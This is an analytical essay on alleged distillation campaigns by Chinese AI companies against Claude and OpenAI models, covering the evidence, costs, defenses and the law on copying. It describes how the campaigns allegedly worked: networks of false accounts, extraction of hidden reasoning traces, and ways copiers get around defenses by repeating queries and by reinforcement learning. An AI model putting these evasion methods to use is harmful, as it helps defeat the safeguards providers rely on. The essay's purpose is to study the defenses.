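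Xiaomi seems to have answered its customers with its own model, then sent the saved sessions to Claude. Most of that traffic started when a free trial of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered the trial partly to gather sessions. The customers probably didn't know that another company would see their data.

Other data came through resellers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but intermediaries there resell access to it, and some also save and sell their users' conversations. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, bought such transcripts. MiniMax allegedly ran its own reselling service through a shell company, offering models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none of its own.

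Resellers make the campaigns hard to count. A company that buys saved transcripts may never send Claude a request, so its use of Claude's answers would not appear in Anthropic's totals. But a reseller's accounts also carry requests from ordinary programmers, which Anthropic has to separate from the distillation requests.

### How strong is the evidence?

Anthropic bases its accusations on IP addresses, request metadata and reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced some of the February accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's published product plans. The evidence is specific and would be hard to explain away if outsiders could examine it, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records.

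The finding that these companies were involved is probably more reliable than the attribution of individual exchanges to each one. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so Anthropic could not assign all of an account's traffic to one company. An error in sorting those requests could change a company's total considerably without affecting the accusation that it was involved.

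Anthropic also has a stake in whether distillation made a large difference. It supports US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and the rapid progress of Chinese models is an obvious argument that the restrictions don't work. In February, Anthropic replied that this progress depends "in significant part" on abilities extracted from American models. That reply works only if the difference was large, which the number of exchanges can't establish.

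The government advisory goes further and calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. But its entry on DeepSeek has a serious problem with dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek used answers from a list of American models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 a month later, so it can't have used answers from those two American models to train either one.

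The agencies may mean later versions. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025 and V3.2 near the end of that year, and it could have trained V3.2 on outputs from both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the entry describes R1 as released in early 2025 and doesn't mention an update, and the two American models also fall outside the period it gives. The accusation therefore can't be true as written, though it could well be true of a later DeepSeek model.

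The advisory's list for Moonshot has a different flaw. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI published for anyone to download and use. Training on that model's answers requires no false accounts, so including it on the list suggests that the agencies did not separate illicit distillation from ordinary distillation.

### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude Fable 5?

The agencies also state that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Lambert had already argued in August that Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect that model.

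The dates mostly support Lambert. The timeline in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has Fable 5 publicly available by about 9 June, and Kimi K3 was in the news by 23 July. Moonshot therefore had about six weeks at most, which might be enough for some late fine-tuning but not for the bulk of the training. Even if Moonshot collected a lot of data, as the agencies say, Lambert could be right that it made little difference.

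Anthropic's report gives the agencies only limited support. It says that only one distillation case involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class, but does not make clear which case. It could be Moonshot's campaign. However, the report also describes Zhipu's attempt to distill Fable's cybersecurity skills, and says that Moonshot's forwarded requests went overwhelmingly to Opus.

The US government had publicly accused Moonshot in July, before the advisory. China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers outside government also objected that there was no evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in Kimi K3 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026). But a developer can both innovate and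 distill, so these innovations do not show that Moonshot trained without Claude's answers.

### How the accused have replied

In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign groups, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his warning that such groups can release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns*.

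The companies themselves have said less. DeepSeek did not immediately answer Reuters about OpenAI's memo in February, and Alibaba had not answered the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when it covered Anthropic's letter in June. That article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later. Tian sees the accusations as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and points out that the whole industry uses distillation.

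Tian is right that distillation is common. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when a lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. Nvidia's recent Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models. But how common distillation is does not address the complaint about using false accounts and tricking models into revealing hidden reasoning. Lambert, who writes Interconnects, would call those practices abuse or jailbreaking and keep the word "distillation" for the training method. Lambert also has an interest in this debate because he helped build the Olmo models, which learned partly from closed models.

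### What the answers would have cost

Suppose each reply contained 2,000 tokens and cost $25 per million tokens, Anthropic's list price for output from Claude Opus 4.6. The 16 million exchanges reported in February would then have cost

16 million × 2,000 × $25 / 1 million = $800,000

The length of the replies matters a great deal, because coding agents can produce far more than 2,000 tokens. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange:

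| Output per exchange | 16 million exchanges (February) | 151 million exchanges (Alibaba) | 190 million exchanges (all five in September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | $0.8 million | $7.6 million | $9.5 million |
| 10,000 tokens | $4 million | $38 million | $47 million |
| 25,000 tokens | $10 million | $94 million | $119 million |

These figures leave out the text sent to Claude. If an agent sends 20,000 tokens of code at $5 per million, that adds 10 cents to the cost of an exchange, twice the cost of a 2,000-token reply. That would add about $15 million across Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, though discounts for repeated text could remove much of it.

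The companies may have paid well below list price. The NSA, CISA and FBI report that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers, and Anthropic reports that the reselling networks used stolen payment cards. Forwarded requests also brought in money, since Moonshot's customers were paying for Kimi. Output from the newer Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $20 per million tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), and using that price would lower the estimates by a fifth.

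These amounts are hard to compare fairly with the cost of training a model. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* puts leading American developers' spending on training compute in the billions. Alibaba's answers would have cost between 0.8% and 9% of $1 billion. But the developers' spending covers many models and failed experiments, and the answers are only one ingredient of a model.

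DeepSeek quoted $5.6 million for training V3, less than even the lowest cost estimate for Alibaba's answers. The agencies call that figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. It also leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical report.

Human experts may be a better comparison, because the answers most directly replace their work. Beren suspects that Chinese companies prefer distillation for the same reason Zyphra does: it is "vastly cheaper" than hiring people to write examples, and much of the quality is the same. China has plenty of experts who could write them. If this is right, cutting off Claude would make Chinese training data slower and more expensive to produce, but not impossible.

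### How much did the answers help?

The strongest sign that the answers were useful is the effort the companies put into getting them. Alibaba allegedly switched to a second group of accounts as soon as Anthropic banned the first. A company probably wouldn't keep doing this for data that didn't help, but its persistence doesn't show how much work the data saved.

Anthropic's own research found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but the company gives no figures. Independent experiments also found that training on reasoning traces produced large gains on some tests, but they started from much weaker models than the companies behind these campaigns now have.

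Lambert, the best-known skeptic, wrote in Interconnects in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the larger campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve the later stages of training but were probably not crucial. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought a set ten times as large would be reasonable. At 2,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total about 300 billion tokens.

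"Negligible" may have been too strong even in February. In August, Lambert put the typical size of a fine-tuning set at about a million prompts, so 150,000 would be 15% of one. The s1 model improved a great deal with only 1,000 examples. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in July make the February judgment out of date anyway, although many of them may have been customer requests that DeepSeek forwarded and never used in training.

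Lambert's broader argument, that reinforcement learning now matters more than distilled answers, holds up better, and Chinese developers have published good work on such training. They have also had help besides distillation. According to Just Security, a senior US official said in February that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia chips, and other Chinese developers have used data centers abroad. Just Security supports sanctions to punish distillation but acknowledges that the benefit developers get from distillation is hard to measure from outside.

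Claude's answers probably saved these companies considerable time and money on coding agents, where Claude was ahead and they concentrated their requests. The public evidence does not support the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the companies' work.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most of the accused companies publish the weights of at least some of their models, so people often use the gap between open-weight and closed models to judge what distillation achieved. Raschka measures this gap in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score.

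On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It scored 337 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

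Other measurements give different answers. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in early 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. One would expect that difference if open-weight developers train for the public tests. On another Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October, two points ahead of Fable 5.1 and three behind Claude Opus 5.5.

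The gap in cybersecurity seems to be larger. Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that in October the best open-weight model for such work, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute had earlier tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro and found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

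None of these figures can show how much distillation contributed, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without it. Moonshot's observed gap is three months. Claude's answers saved it about two months if it would otherwise have been five months behind, or six if it would have been nine months behind.

Past releases also show that a small gap does not require illicit distillation. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its 2024 release, and Meta is not accused in any of these disclosures. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind at its release, and Kimi K3 was 95.

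The gap also depends on when closed developers release their models. If a company keeps a finished model private for three months, its open rivals look three months closer than they are. A steady gap of a few months could arise because a company learns from each new Claude model or because it independently reproduces each advance. Kevin Xu, an investor quoted by Lambert, suspects that relying on distillation may even keep Chinese companies from learning the techniques they would need to take the lead.

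The gap may be larger in cybersecurity because safeguards limited distillation. Anthropic's strictest safeguards cover that field, and Zhipu reportedly gave up on distilling Fable's cyber skills. Open-weight developers may also have put less work into cybersecurity than into general coding. We can't tell these explanations apart from the estimates of 93 days and 6 to 7 months, which come from different tests on different dates.

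## Can a provider sell access without giving the model away?

Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* why changing individual answers probably can't stop distillation without making the product worse. They give the example of a customer who asks a model to prove a theorem. A mathematician wants every step so they can check the argument, and a copier wants the same steps to train a student model. The two requests look the same, so a provider that leaves out steps to hinder the copier also withholds them from the mathematician.

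Providers can still make copying slower and more expensive. Many have already restricted access to token probabilities, which protects a model's final layer but not the text it produces. They can also check who opens an account, look for accounts that work together, block suspicious requests, hide the model's reasoning or alter its answers. All of these measures make the service worse for honest customers in some way.

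### Checking who opens an account

Identity and payment checks make false accounts harder to create. A provider might ask for a phone number, company documents or a payment card in the customer's name. A real customer can easily supply these once, but faking them thousands of times is tedious.

The extra cost may still be small for a large company. Anthropic's June letter accused Alibaba of using 25,000 accounts for 28.8 million exchanges. A stricter check that added $20 to the cost of each account would have cost Alibaba $500,000. At list prices, the exchanges would have cost about $1.4 million if each reply was 2,000 tokens long, so the check would have raised the bill by about a third. With replies of 10,000 tokens, it would have added only 7%.

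Resellers weaken these checks further, because a company that buys saved transcripts from them doesn't need an account. The checks also take up honest customers' time and reduce their privacy, and some customers won't have the required documents.

### Spotting accounts that work together

Each of a copier's accounts can look ordinary on its own. Alibaba's 25,000 accounts averaged about 26 exchanges a day per account, which is light use for a programmer with a coding agent. Providers therefore look for links between accounts. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, apparently to spread the load and avoid detection.

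OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an operation that was spread even more thinly across users and aimed to extract the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. The company first noticed it in early July. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, an average of four each. By 28 July the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000, and OpenAI says it "fully disrupted" the operation that day.

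The operators had recovered protected reasoning traces, and OpenAI has since fixed the weakness that let them do so. It also banned the accounts, tightened its signup controls and expanded its network monitoring. OpenAI linked a core group of the users to Moonshot, but Johnson notes that it published no technical evidence of the link. OpenAI says other companies' models had the same weakness, and it shared what it knew through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

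Banning a copier's accounts stops it only briefly if it has more ready. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. That network also mixed in unrelated requests to hide the pattern. If a provider responds by linking accounts on weaker evidence, it will sometimes ban people who merely share an office network or a reseller.

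Javaheri and colleagues think that providers have mostly detected coordinated campaigns after the fact, and that detecting them in real time is hard when the requests come from many places. They still consider real-time detection an important research direction. A provider that recognizes that the requests belong to one campaign can also stop copiers who use its model to grade a student model's answers, which it could not do by hiding the model's reasoning.

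### Blocking extraction attempts

An extraction classifier is a model that flags requests that seem designed to draw out protected reasoning. The provider can then block those requests or investigate the accounts that sent them. Anthropic lists improved classifiers among its defenses, along with bans and limits on what customers can do with hidden reasoning.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, gives the only measured result from a large provider. Early evidence suggests that its new methods have cut the data copiers harvest by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the same range as a ratio, with copiers now extracting "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens. 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic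 banned tens of thousands of accounts and puts the rate of false positives below 0.1%. Anthropic also considers the system roughly as robust as its safeguards against helping people make biological weapons.

A false positive rate of 0.1% would hardly affect someone who asks ten questions a day. But if the rate applies to each request, a coding agent that makes 1,000 requests could have a 63% chance of having at least one wrongly blocked, assuming that the mistakes are independent. Honest customers could also account for most of the blocks. Suppose one request in 2,000 is an extraction attempt and the system catches 95% of them. Out of 2 million requests, it would correctly block 950 and wrongly block up to about 2,000.

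The reduction is harder to judge. It reflects several measures together, so it can't all be attributed to classifiers. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognizes. If some copiers have learned to avoid detection, the total leaves out what they extract, and the real reduction is smaller. After watching these campaigns for months, Anthropic is probably right that extraction fell, but nobody outside the company can check by how much.

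### Hiding the reasoning

Claude, GPT and Gemini models now generally return a summary of their reasoning along with the full answer. This should make their output less useful to copiers, who want the full reasoning traces. Summaries also help keep passwords and other secrets in the full trace from leaking. However, a customer who sees only a summary may not be able to tell where the model went wrong.

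Javaheri and colleagues tested how well summaries protect a teacher model. They trained one copy of a small Llama model on material derived from the teacher's summaries and answers, and another on the teacher's full traces. The copy trained from summaries did worse at first. After reinforcement learning, the two scored about the same on the harder mathematics tests, and both did better than a model that had learned nothing from the teacher. Results were similar with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini as teachers.

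Reinforcement learning can close such a gap because it builds on rare successes. Suppose that after distillation one student solves a hard problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 2%. The first looks five times better on an ordinary test. But if each makes 64 attempts, the first almost certainly succeeds at least once, and the second does so 73% of the time, so the grader usually has a correct attempt to reward for either student.

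These experiments show that a student's score right after distillation can make a defense look much stronger than it is. They used only mathematics problems and students of at most 3 billion parameters, so summaries may still give a frontier coding agent some protection.

### Tying a trace to its conversation

Some customers' software needs the model's earlier reasoning, even though the customer can't read it. Anthropic's API therefore returns the reasoning as an encrypted block, which the software sends back with the next message so that Claude can continue from it.

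Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that prevents copiers from misusing these blocks. When a block is sent back, the API compares the accompanying system prompt, tools and messages with those that produced the block, and returns an error if they don't match. The check applies to everyone who uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On four other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, because Anthropic finds that distillation is most concentrated among new accounts.

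On some models, a block works only for the account that created it or a linked account. This makes it harder for a banned copier to move saved conversations to a new account. It also protects honest customers who share a transcript without realizing that the hidden reasoning contains private information.

The main burden falls on developers whose software edits conversations in progress. Many agents, for example, shorten old messages when a conversation gets too long, or add and remove tools along the way. Anthropic offers new features for making these edits without triggering the error. Developers can also have the API discard the affected reasoning, but Claude then has to work without it, which can use significantly more tokens. People who use Claude through Anthropic's own apps don't have to change anything.

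Binding protects only the hidden reasoning. A copier still gets the summary and the answer, which were enough to train the small student models in the experiments on summaries.

### Spoiling the answers as training data

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed showing customers the full reasoning but choosing its words so that a student model trained on them learns badly. The provider doesn't know which model the copier will train, so it uses a small *proxy* model instead. It makes a second version of the proxy by shifting its weights slightly in the direction that worsens its performance on a task such as mathematics. If the worse version gives a token a higher probability than the original proxy does, training on that token would tend to push a student in the same bad direction. The method makes the provider's model more likely to use such tokens.

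Write p(v) for the teacher's probability of token v. Let Δ(v) be the log-probability that the worse proxy gives v, minus the log-probability that the original proxy gives it, divided by the size of the change in the weights. At a temperature of 1, the teacher picks each token with a probability proportional to

p(v) × exp(λΔ(v))

The provider sets λ. At zero the teacher writes normally, and higher values spoil the text more. Suppose the teacher is working out 03/04/2025 in a letter with an American phone number, and has written "The number is American, so the". With made-up values for λΔ, its next word changes like this:

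| Next word | How the sentence continues | Normal probability | λΔ | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| month | "month comes first" | 90% | 0 | 67% |
| first | "first number is the month" | 9% | 1 | 18% |
| day | "day comes first" | 1% | 3 | 15% |

The second continuation is a harmless change of wording. The third, which is now 15 times as likely, would teach a student the wrong rule but would also give a customer the wrong date.

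In the best-known result, from Savani and colleagues, a teacher with 7 billion parameters kept 70% accuracy on grade-school mathematics, while a student trained on its traces did worse than if it had never seen them. Making the teacher's choice of words more random also harmed the student, but only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%. Their method is clearly better than adding randomness, but it still makes the teacher less accurate. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at about 20% for the teacher and 40% for the student, and few customers would pay for a model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy.

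Later methods try to reduce this cost:

- *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the trace so that people can still follow it but students learn less. It points out that a trace's "self-talk" contains little reasoning but is hard for a student to predict.
- *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) found that antidistillation sampling often produced bad grammar, nonsense words and endless repetition. Users notice such text, and copiers can tell it from clean text. Its own method keeps the text coherent and still makes students worse.
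- *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) lets the model finish its answer before changing the trace, so the changes can't make the answer wrong.

Protecting the answer in this way helps customers who never read the reasoning, but those who do read it get a trace deliberately made harder to learn from. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026), which also tries to improve this trade-off, acknowledges that unnatural traces make a model less useful to legitimate users as well as harder to imitate. Altering the traces can also be slow. *The Distillation Game* reports an overhead of about 2.9 times the teacher's running time for the leading method on grade-school mathematics, and 1.6 times for its own.

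### What happens when the copier adapts

Most of these studies assumed that the copier asks each question once and trains on the unedited answer. When Libon and colleagues relaxed this assumption slightly, cleaning up the collected text was enough to recover much of the student's lost accuracy, and doubling the number of queries recovered nearly all of it at the milder settings.

A provider can't easily forbid repeat queries, because degraded answers also make honest customers ask again. If attempts are independent, a customer needs an average of 1.11 attempts to get a correct answer from a model that is right 90% of the time, and 1.43 from one that is right 70% of the time. A copier can therefore repeat questions more often without standing out. *The Distillation Game* found a related problem. Student models that gave more weight to the most instructive traces scored roughly 50% higher than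 the usual tests had suggested.

Javaheri and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. They spoiled a teacher's traces at three strengths and compared the students with one that had learned from clean traces:

| Strength | Teacher's loss of accuracy | Student just after distillation | Student after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | Worse | About the same |
| Mild | 30% | Worse | About the same |
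| High | 86% | Worse | Still worse |

At the highest strength the students stayed weak, but the teacher became almost useless too. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a commercial product. The models were very small (the student had half a billion parameters), so the exact thresholds may not hold for larger ones. Still, three studies using different methods all found that earlier tests exaggerated the protection.

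A provider could alter answers only for accounts it suspects, which would leave most customers unaffected. Providers have already deployed similar measures. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of the exposed Claude Code source, which found that Anthropic's API could silently add fake tool definitions to some sessions. The risk is to customers whom the provider suspects by mistake, because they could complain about an error message but may never notice a subtly worse answer.

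### Marking answers to recognize a copy later

A watermark may reveal a copy after it is made, though it doesn't prevent copying. In a common design, a secret key and the last few tokens determine which possible next tokens count as "green". The provider slightly raises the probability of green tokens. A reader won't notice, but anyone with the key can count them.

*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) adapts this idea to distillation. It uses a proxy student to choose changes that are likely to give a real student the same preference for green words. The provider can then test for that preference by running the suspected copy on a set of prompts.

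The test gets much stronger with more text. If half of all words are green at each step, an unrelated model that writes 1,000 words should use about 500 green ones, with a standard deviation of about 16, so a count of 510 could easily be chance. But if a model used 51% green words over 100,000 words, that would be more than six standard deviations above chance, provided the words behave like independent draws.

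This affects customers little, since it only makes the model slightly more likely to use some words. But the provider needs access to the suspected model, and Javaheri and colleagues warn that subtle patterns in text often disappear when someone rephrases it. A positive result also wouldn't show how the marked text got into the training data. People often post chatbot answers online, so a developer could collect many of them without opening a false account.

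### Keeping the strongest models back

A provider can offer its strongest model only to customers it has vetted, or sell it to everyone but block the subjects where a copy would be most dangerous. Anthropic took the second approach with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards stop it from answering cybersecurity questions. Javaheri and colleagues doubt most defenses that work on single answers but consider this one sensible.

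The best evidence that such safeguards work is Zhipu's attempt to distill Fable's cybersecurity skills, which Anthropic says they defeated. But Anthropic also says that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading US models while developing GLM-5.3. If both statements are right, Zhipu turned to less protected models for what it couldn't get from Fable. In that case, the safeguards kept Fable's skills out of GLM-5.3, which probably made it weaker, but they didn't stop Zhipu from copying other models.

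Other uses of a teacher model are even easier to move to another provider. Interconnects points out that much distillation is routine work, such as cleaning up existing data, which many APIs can do, although one is usually best. A provider that blocks this work may therefore send the copier to a competitor. Anthropic limits transfers of conversations and reasoning from its more advanced models to its weaker ones with looser safeguards.

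Honest customers notice these limits more than most other limits. Security staff need the same knowledge to protect a network as an intruder needs to attack it, and they can't get it from a model that refuses to discuss the subject. Safeguards can also interfere with unrelated work, as Fable 5's did with ProgramBench.

### Do fewer harvested tokens mean a weaker student?

Anthropic's result measures how much text copiers get, but Anthropic's concern is what the copiers' models can do. Reducing the amount of text may not make those models less capable. If Anthropic's defenses had reduced Alibaba's 151 million exchanges by 90%, about 15 million would have remained. A 99% reduction would have left 1.5 million, nearly twice the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to train its own student models and far more than the 1,000 needed for the s1 model.

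That comparison somewhat understates how well the defenses work. Many of Alibaba's exchanges probably never became training examples, while DeepSeek could choose its 800,000 freely. A copier with less material can't be as selective, and may have too little for long coding tasks or unusual subjects. But copiers can partly replace the missing reasoning with summaries and final answers. My best guess is that the defenses make the student model weaker at first, but that the difference is smaller once its developer has finished training it.

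An experiment could measure that difference. Researchers would train three identical copies of a strong open model, the first on no data from the teacher, the second on what a copier could collect before the defenses, and the third on what a copier can collect now. They would then give each copy the same reinforcement learning and score it on private tests in the fields that copiers target, such as coding with tools. They should also record how much extra reinforcement learning the third copy needs to catch up with the second, to estimate the defenses' value in money and time.

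Anthropic is in the best position to run this experiment because it has records of what copiers collected before and after the change. According to Javaheri and colleagues, earlier evaluations, including one in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, tested student models right after distillation. If the third copy never catches up, the defenses protect abilities as well as text, but if it catches up after a few extra days of training, they only delay copiers by those few days.

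## Does the law protect a system's behavior?

Technical defenses slow copiers down but do not reliably stop them, so developers also look to the law. The law gives them little power to stop others from copying a system's behavior. A rival may generally write a program that behaves exactly like an existing one, and no kind of intellectual property clearly covers an AI model's answers. The law is stricter about how a copier got access, so the best claims against the distillation campaigns concern false accounts and evaded bans.

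### Copyright covers the code, not what it does

Copyright in a program protects its expression, meaning the text of the code and, to some extent, its detailed structure. The US Copyright Act excludes any "idea, procedure, process, system" or "method of operation" from protection. The owner of the date tool can stop people from copying its code, but not from writing another tool that turns 03/04/2025 into "Tuesday, 4 March 2025", or even one that repeats its mistake about 1900.

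Someone who wants to learn what a program does may first have to copy it, for example to translate it into a form that people can read. In the United States, *fair use* allows some copying without permission. Three American cases and one European case set out most of the rules:

| Case | What the defendant did | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| Sega v. Accolade (US appeals court, 1992) | Copied and decoded Sega's games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console | This is fair use if it is the only way to reach the unprotected functional parts and the copier has a legitimate reason |
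| Sony v. Connectix (US appeals court, 2000) | Repeatedly copied the PlayStation's BIOS while writing software that ran PlayStation games on a computer | The copies made along the way were fair use, and the finished product contained none of Sony's code |
| Google v. Oracle (US Supreme Court, 2021) | Copied about 11,500 lines from Java so that programmers could use familiar commands on Android | This was fair use, whether or not copyright covered those lines |
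| SAS Institute v. World Programming (EU Court of Justice, 2012) | Studied a licensed copy of SAS's software, without its source code, and wrote a substitute | Copyright does not cover a program's functionality, its programming language or the format of its data files |

None of these courts required a clean room. Connectix's engineers ran Sony's BIOS while writing their own, and Connectix still won. A clean room is useful as evidence, because a person who writes similar code independently does not infringe copyright. In NEC v. Intel (1989), a programmer who had not seen Intel's code wrote a new version from a specification. The new version resembled both companies' code, which helped persuade the judge that the hardware, not copying, explained the similarities.

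Reed Smith, a law firm, points out that a clean room is no defense against a patent claim. A patent can cover any implementation of a method, even one by someone who invented the method independently. But the owner has to apply for the patent and publish the method, and since 2014 US courts have rejected many software patents as too abstract.

### Rewrites by AI models

A model trained on the original code is not a clean team in the traditional sense, and Reed Smith treats it as an open question whether such a model's rewrite is an independent creation. Exposure to the original helps the owner prove access, but to prove infringement, the owner also has to show that the new code contains protected expression from the old.

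Courts often compare programs by setting aside ideas, standard techniques and anything the program's function requires, then comparing what is left. This can reveal a copied structure even when every line is different. But if a model has memorized only an algorithm, copyright doesn't protect what it memorized. Neither Reed Smith nor Meeker cites a ruling on an AI-assisted rewrite.

Ownership of the new code is also uncertain. In Thaler v. Perlmutter (2025), a US appeals court held that a copyrighted work needs a human author, and in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. A person can still claim the parts they wrote, and perhaps the way they selected and arranged the rest. Someone who typed a list of requirements and accepted the result may own very little. A company could therefore escape a license by having a model rewrite the software, but be unable to stop others from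 copying the rewrite.

Test suites are code, so copyright can cover them. Next.js has an open-source license, which let Cloudflare reuse its tests as long as it kept the copyright notice. Without a license, someone who gives a test suite to an agent would have to rely on fair use. They could cite Sega and Connectix, but those companies had to copy code to learn what it did, whereas a copier who can run the original program doesn't need the owner's tests. It is safer to run the program and write new tests from its outputs, because the output a program gives for a particular input is a fact, which copyright doesn't protect.

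Open-source advocates worry that easy rewrites will make copyleft licenses unenforceable. Meeker agrees that copyleft is dying, but thinks it has been declining slowly for other reasons. A project's name falls under trademark law, so a maintainer's right to rewrite the code doesn't automatically include the right to keep the name. Meeker thinks Blanchard may effectively control chardet's name after maintaining the project for so long.

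### Are a model's answers anyone's property?

An AI provider would have trouble suing a distiller for copyright infringement. Under American law, an answer that a model generated by itself has no human author and so no copyright. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms also give customers whatever rights the companies have in the answers. A student model may learn to solve the same problems without reproducing the teacher's text.

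A *trade secret* is valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Weights fit this definition well. But the US Defend Trade Secrets Act allows reverse engineering and prohibits only "improper means", such as theft, bribery and misrepresentation. A company that opens thousands of false accounts to study a model's behavior is arguably engaged in both reverse engineering and misrepresentation.

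The closest precedent is Compulife v. Newman. Compulife kept a database of life insurance rates and let anyone get free quotes from it online. Competitors had a hacker collect more than 43 million quotes with a bot. In 2020, a US appeals court held that this could be improper even though the public could look up any single quote, because nobody could have collected so many by hand. The trial court then ruled that the competitors had misappropriated Compulife's trade secrets, and the appeals court upheld that ruling in 2024.

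The comparison with distillation is imperfect because each quote came straight from the secret database, while a model's answers aren't pieces of its weights. The provider would probably have to claim something other than the weights as its secret. Hidden reasoning traces, like those the operators of the July campaign recovered from OpenAI's models, are the best candidate because customers aren't shown them. Final answers are a much weaker candidate because the provider gives them to customers. Just Security calls it a novel question whether extracted outputs can be trade secrets at all.

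AI companies increasingly use trade secret suits because they have few other kinds of intellectual property, according to lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. In June 2026, however, a judge dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its confidential information, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. That suit was about former employees rather than distillation, but a company that buys Claude transcripts from a reseller could also argue that it did not knowingly obtain confidential information. The argument would be less convincing if the seller had no right to resell access.

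### What terms of service can do

The leading providers' terms forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing model. A provider can close the account of anyone who breaks this rule and sue them for damages. But terms bind only people who accept them, and someone who collects ChatGPT answers from public websites may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms.

In the United States, copyright law can also override a contract. The lyrics website Genius suspected Google of copying its transcriptions, so it marked them with a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes, which then appeared in Google's search results. Genius sued for breach of contract, but an appeals court rejected the claim in 2022 because it was too similar to a copyright claim. Genius could not sue for copyright infringement instead because it did not own the copyright in the lyrics. An AI provider that doesn't own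 the copyright in its model's answers could face the same problem, although some other courts are more willing to enforce contract terms against copying.

The dispute between SAS and World Programming shows how much legal protection depends on the country. In the EU, a contract cannot take away a lawful user's right to observe, study and test a program to discover the ideas behind it. In the United States, SAS sued World Programming for breaking the license terms and for deceiving SAS about whether it intended to follow them, and won about $79 million. An appeals court upheld the award in 2017, but an English court later refused to enforce it.

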